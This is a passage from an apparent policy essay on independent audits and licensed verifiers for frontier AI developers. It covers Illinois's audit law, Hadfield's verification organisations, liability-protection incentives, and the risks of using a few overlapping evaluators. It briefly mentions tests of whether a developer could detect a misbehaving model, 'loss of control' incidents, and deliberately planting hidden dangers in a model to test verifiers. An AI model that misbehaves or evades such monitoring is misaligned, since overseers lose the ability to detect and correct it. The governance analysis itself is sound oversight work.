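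Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial ties before they start, work to defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. OpenAI has adopted a little of this in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, whose protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Desai also argues that technical evaluators know how models behave and traditional auditors know how to test a company's controls and evidence, but each group lacks the other's skills. She welcomes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's certificate for AI agents.

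Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, argues similarly in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market protects both the public and careful auditors from cheaper rivals who don't do the work properly. Both firms sell such audits, and qualification rules would probably favour established firms like theirs over small research groups. But Gujarat's audit market supports Sullivan's worry, since plants there paid auditors well below the cost of an honest audit.

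The Delve allegations are a reason not to expect too much from the remedy. SOC 2 audits already had licensed accountants, professional standards and peer review when Delve's clients allegedly received hundreds of reports with identical test results. Qualifications and quality review help only if someone compares the finished reports with what the auditors found.

### Illinois: an audit that the law requires

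Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. California's and New York's laws on the most powerful models mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

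*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) reproduces a column arguing that the statute requires an audit and describes "a profession that does not exist." The groups that can test advanced models are small and mostly non-profit, and the large accounting firms have little experience with such testing. Developers and auditors have a little over a year to prepare.

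In 2028 every large developer covered by the Illinois law will need an audit, so having one will not show that a company is careful. Readers will learn something only from the auditor's findings. If developers pick and pay their auditors and the findings stay private, the audits will be done under the same conditions that made Gujarat's unreliable. They could be much more useful if the state assigns the auditors or repeats some of their tests.

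### The case for licensed verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, wants the government to go beyond audits of this kind. She and colleagues at the non-profit Fathom developed the idea of the independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to test AI developers' products against set standards. Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an early version in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Governments would set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators, who would compete to find better ways of achieving those outcomes.

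Hadfield uses a June 2026 dispute as her example in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026). The federal government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. Anthropic replied that the technique that worried officials was not dangerous, that rival models could do the same, and that it had seen almost none of the government's evidence. Both the company and the government were asking the public to take their word, and there was no neutral party to consult.

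She distinguishes verification from an audit of whether a developer kept its promises. Laws that make developers publish safety plans leave them "grading their own homework," while an IVO would run something closer to a crash test. A company could follow a weak safety plan perfectly and pass an audit, but still fail the IVO's test.

Hadfield supports the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, would decide how much risk is acceptable, together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts. Verification would be compulsory for the most powerful models. IVOs would monitor those models continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. If an IVO found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block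 it.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked on AI at the White House, proposed a similar design for a different reason. He thinks lawsuits are an unpredictable way to decide how careful an AI developer should have been. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that developers could choose to submit to oversight by a licensed private body and, in return, be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A developer that behaved recklessly or deceitfully would lose the protection, and the government could revoke the licence of a private body that was too lax.

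California considered a version of this in 2025 with SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney that failed. It would have let the attorney general designate private certifiers and withdraw the designation. The certifiers would have reported every year to the attorney general and the legislature. A certified developer sued over an injury would have had a legal advantage in showing that it had taken reasonable care.

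| Scheme | Who approves the outside body | Who decides what is safe enough | What a developer gains by passing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company that hires it | The company, with standards developed alongside other signatories | Goodwill, but no legal benefit | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| Great American AI Act | The federal government, through a licence | CAISI, with other agencies and outside experts | Less risk that a court blocks the product | Proposed |
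| Ball's framework | The government, through a licence | The private body | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | An academic proposal |
| California's SB 813 | The state attorney general | The private body, under a plan the attorney general accepts | A legal advantage in injury lawsuits | Failed |

Connecticut is piloting the idea. Hadfield describes the state schemes as markets that companies can choose to join, aimed at everyday but serious risks such as unreliable business agents or chatbots that might encourage a teenager to self-harm.

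The FRONTIER Act, another federal bill, also relies on licensed IVOs. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. Staff make contemporaneous records when they take a decision, rather than later when an auditor asks. METR's first review of Anthropic shows why these records matter, since the company corrected its account of the pressure in training only after METR asked for details.

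Neither federal proposal is close to becoming law. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reported at the end of September that Trump still opposed federal legislation and that Congress was at an impasse. Bills that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Whether the government would need the verifiers

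Weil objects that officials would need the same expertise as the verifiers to recognise a lax verifier. If so, they may know enough to test the models themselves. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that there are only about five labs to assess, and suggests that with so few, government assessment could be faster and more independent.

The small number of companies weakens one of the best arguments for private verifiers, that checking a sample of their work costs much less than doing all of it. Repeating a fifth of the readings made sense in Gujarat, where the regulator had hundreds of plants to watch. If IVOs reported twice a year on each of the six companies in the accord, there would be 12 reports a year, and a fifth of them would be two or three. To check even those, the government would need people able to repeat a full assessment, and once it had them, doing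 all 12 would not be much harder.

Hadfield answers that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Researchers can attack a model and learn a great deal, but they can't say when they have tested it enough to call it safe. Someone has to quickly develop a science of testing and revise it as models improve. The best independent work now comes from a few small groups that depend on whatever access they can negotiate, and she expects a licensed market to bring in investment and talent.

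Outside evaluators have trouble getting funding. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which reposts a CNBC report, quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian: "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" A legal requirement would give them paying customers. But Congress could give the money to CAISI instead, so the argument for a requirement depends on private bodies being better at inventing tests. They may be, because they can pay more and hire faster than a government agency, and several teams are likely to try more approaches than one.

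But this answer makes the licensing problem harder. If nobody can yet say when a model has had enough testing, officials can't easily say which IVOs test enough. An IVO with weak methods could keep its licence for years, particularly if developers prefer it. CAISI could partly solve this by training a model to contain several hidden dangers and seeing how many of them each IVO finds. This would take much less skill than inventing the tests, because officials would already know the answers, but it would only measure how well an IVO finds the kinds of danger that officials thought to plant.

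How well officials can supervise verifiers also depends on the type of harm. Suppose one IVO certifies chatbots that encourage self-harm in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a stricter IVO allows only 1 in 100,000. A regulator that checked a million conversations from each IVO's chatbots would expect to find about 100 bad ones for the first and 10 for the second. It could quickly identify the lax verifier and revoke its licence. But a regulator can't count catastrophes that have never happened. The IVO model is therefore better suited to the everyday risks that states are starting with than to the extreme risks for which the federal proposal would make it compulsory.

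The case for direct government assessment is stronger for the extreme risks. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models itself, and its narrow conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview held up better than most of the private endorsements. But officials, like private endorsers, may ask the public to accept a verdict without seeing the evidence, as the Fable 5 dispute shows. A president who wanted a company to succeed or fail could also pressure government assessors. Licensed verifiers would offer some protection against such pressure if they could publish findings the government disliked.

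### What legal protection does to a certificate

Developers have good reason to want protection from lawsuits. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control." Duball reports that OpenAI also faces a class action over the break-in. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

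A benefit of this kind changes which companies seek a certificate. Suppose an audit costs $1.5 million whether or not the developer passes, and a certificate brings $2 million in extra business. A careful developer that passes 95% of the time can expect $1.9 million in extra business from applying, which is more than the fee. A careless developer that passes 40% of the time can expect only $800,000, so it doesn't apply. Every certified developer is then careful, even though the auditor would often pass a careless one.

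A certificate might also protect its holder from lawsuits. That protection might be worth $1 million to a careful developer and $10 million to a careless one, which expects many more claims. A careless developer would then gain $4.8 million on average by applying, so it would apply too. The auditor would certify 760 careful developers and 80 careless ones, so a buyer who sees a certificate should be only about 90% sure that its holder is careful. The certificate would be weaker evidence, even though the auditor's methods hadn't changed, because careless developers would have a strong reason to apply.

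Legal protection for certified developers can also leave people injured by their products without compensation, whereas an insurer pays when a claim it guaranteed turns out to be false. The certifier loses its licence at worst, and only if someone shows that it should have noticed the danger.

Lawsuits are one way to find out whether a certified control worked, because the injured person in an American civil case can usually demand the company's internal documents. If a certificate lets a company end the case before that stage, some false certificates will never be discovered, and the certifier will keep a better record than it deserves. A presumption of reasonable care does much less harm than immunity, because the victim can still collect evidence to overturn it.

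The main argument for protection is that a voluntary scheme may attract few developers without it. A careful company that expects a certificate to bring little extra business might skip the audit, and then no outsider would examine it. Ball's limits on reckless and deceitful behaviour would also exclude some of the worst applicants, if victims could still get the documents needed to prove recklessness.

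Critics of the accord want to move in the opposite direction. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said in WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that reducing the harms requires "robust legal liability," regulation and an end to the race between developers. A compulsory scheme such as the Great American AI Act would not need to offer legal protection to attract applicants. But developers would then need the certificate whether or not anyone believed it, in the same way that many bond buyers needed ratings.

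### A few evaluators for six developers

METR is already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and it studied Google and Meta earlier in 2026. If the remaining signatories choose from the same few groups, a weakness in one group's methods could affect several audits.

Suppose all six companies' models share a hidden flaw, perhaps because the companies train them in similar ways. Suppose also that any one evaluator's method has a 30% chance of missing it. If six evaluators used six unrelated methods, the chance that all of them missed the flaw would be less than 1 in 1,000. With three evaluators using unrelated methods and each examining two companies, the chance would be about 3%. If all the evaluators used the same method, it would be 30%, no matter how many organisations signed the reports.

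Some of the evaluators' methods overlap, including their reliance on models' written reasoning. AI agents helped with the Hugging Face investigation, and other evaluators may use similar agents because they face the same volume of records. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the Hugging Face investigators, later wrote that the agents' analyses in that investigation were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand."

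Evaluators who worry about the same few catastrophes may also pay less attention to other dangers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism.

OpenAI's four assessors have more varied specialities, but they mostly work on different questions, so if one made a mistake, the other three would usually not notice. The main overlap is in monitoring, where both METR and Apollo will test whether OpenAI could detect a misbehaving model. If they use different methods and don't see each other's drafts, their agreement on that question would be much stronger evidence than either report alone.

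An evaluator that serves several developers gains experience, and its staff may recognise at one company a problem they first saw at another. Confidentiality limits how far they can use this experience. METR, for example, keeps some of its Anthropic work secret even from other METR staff. An evaluator that found a dangerous flaw at one company might therefore have to keep quiet about it while assessing the next. The companies could agree in advance to let evaluators pass on warnings about shared dangers without naming the company where they found them.

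Choosing more varied evaluators would not correct a mistake in the standards. The six companies agreed to develop standards together, and each must set its own minimum by 31 January. If they all leave out the same danger, six auditors could each accurately report that a company's controls work as intended without mentioning that danger.
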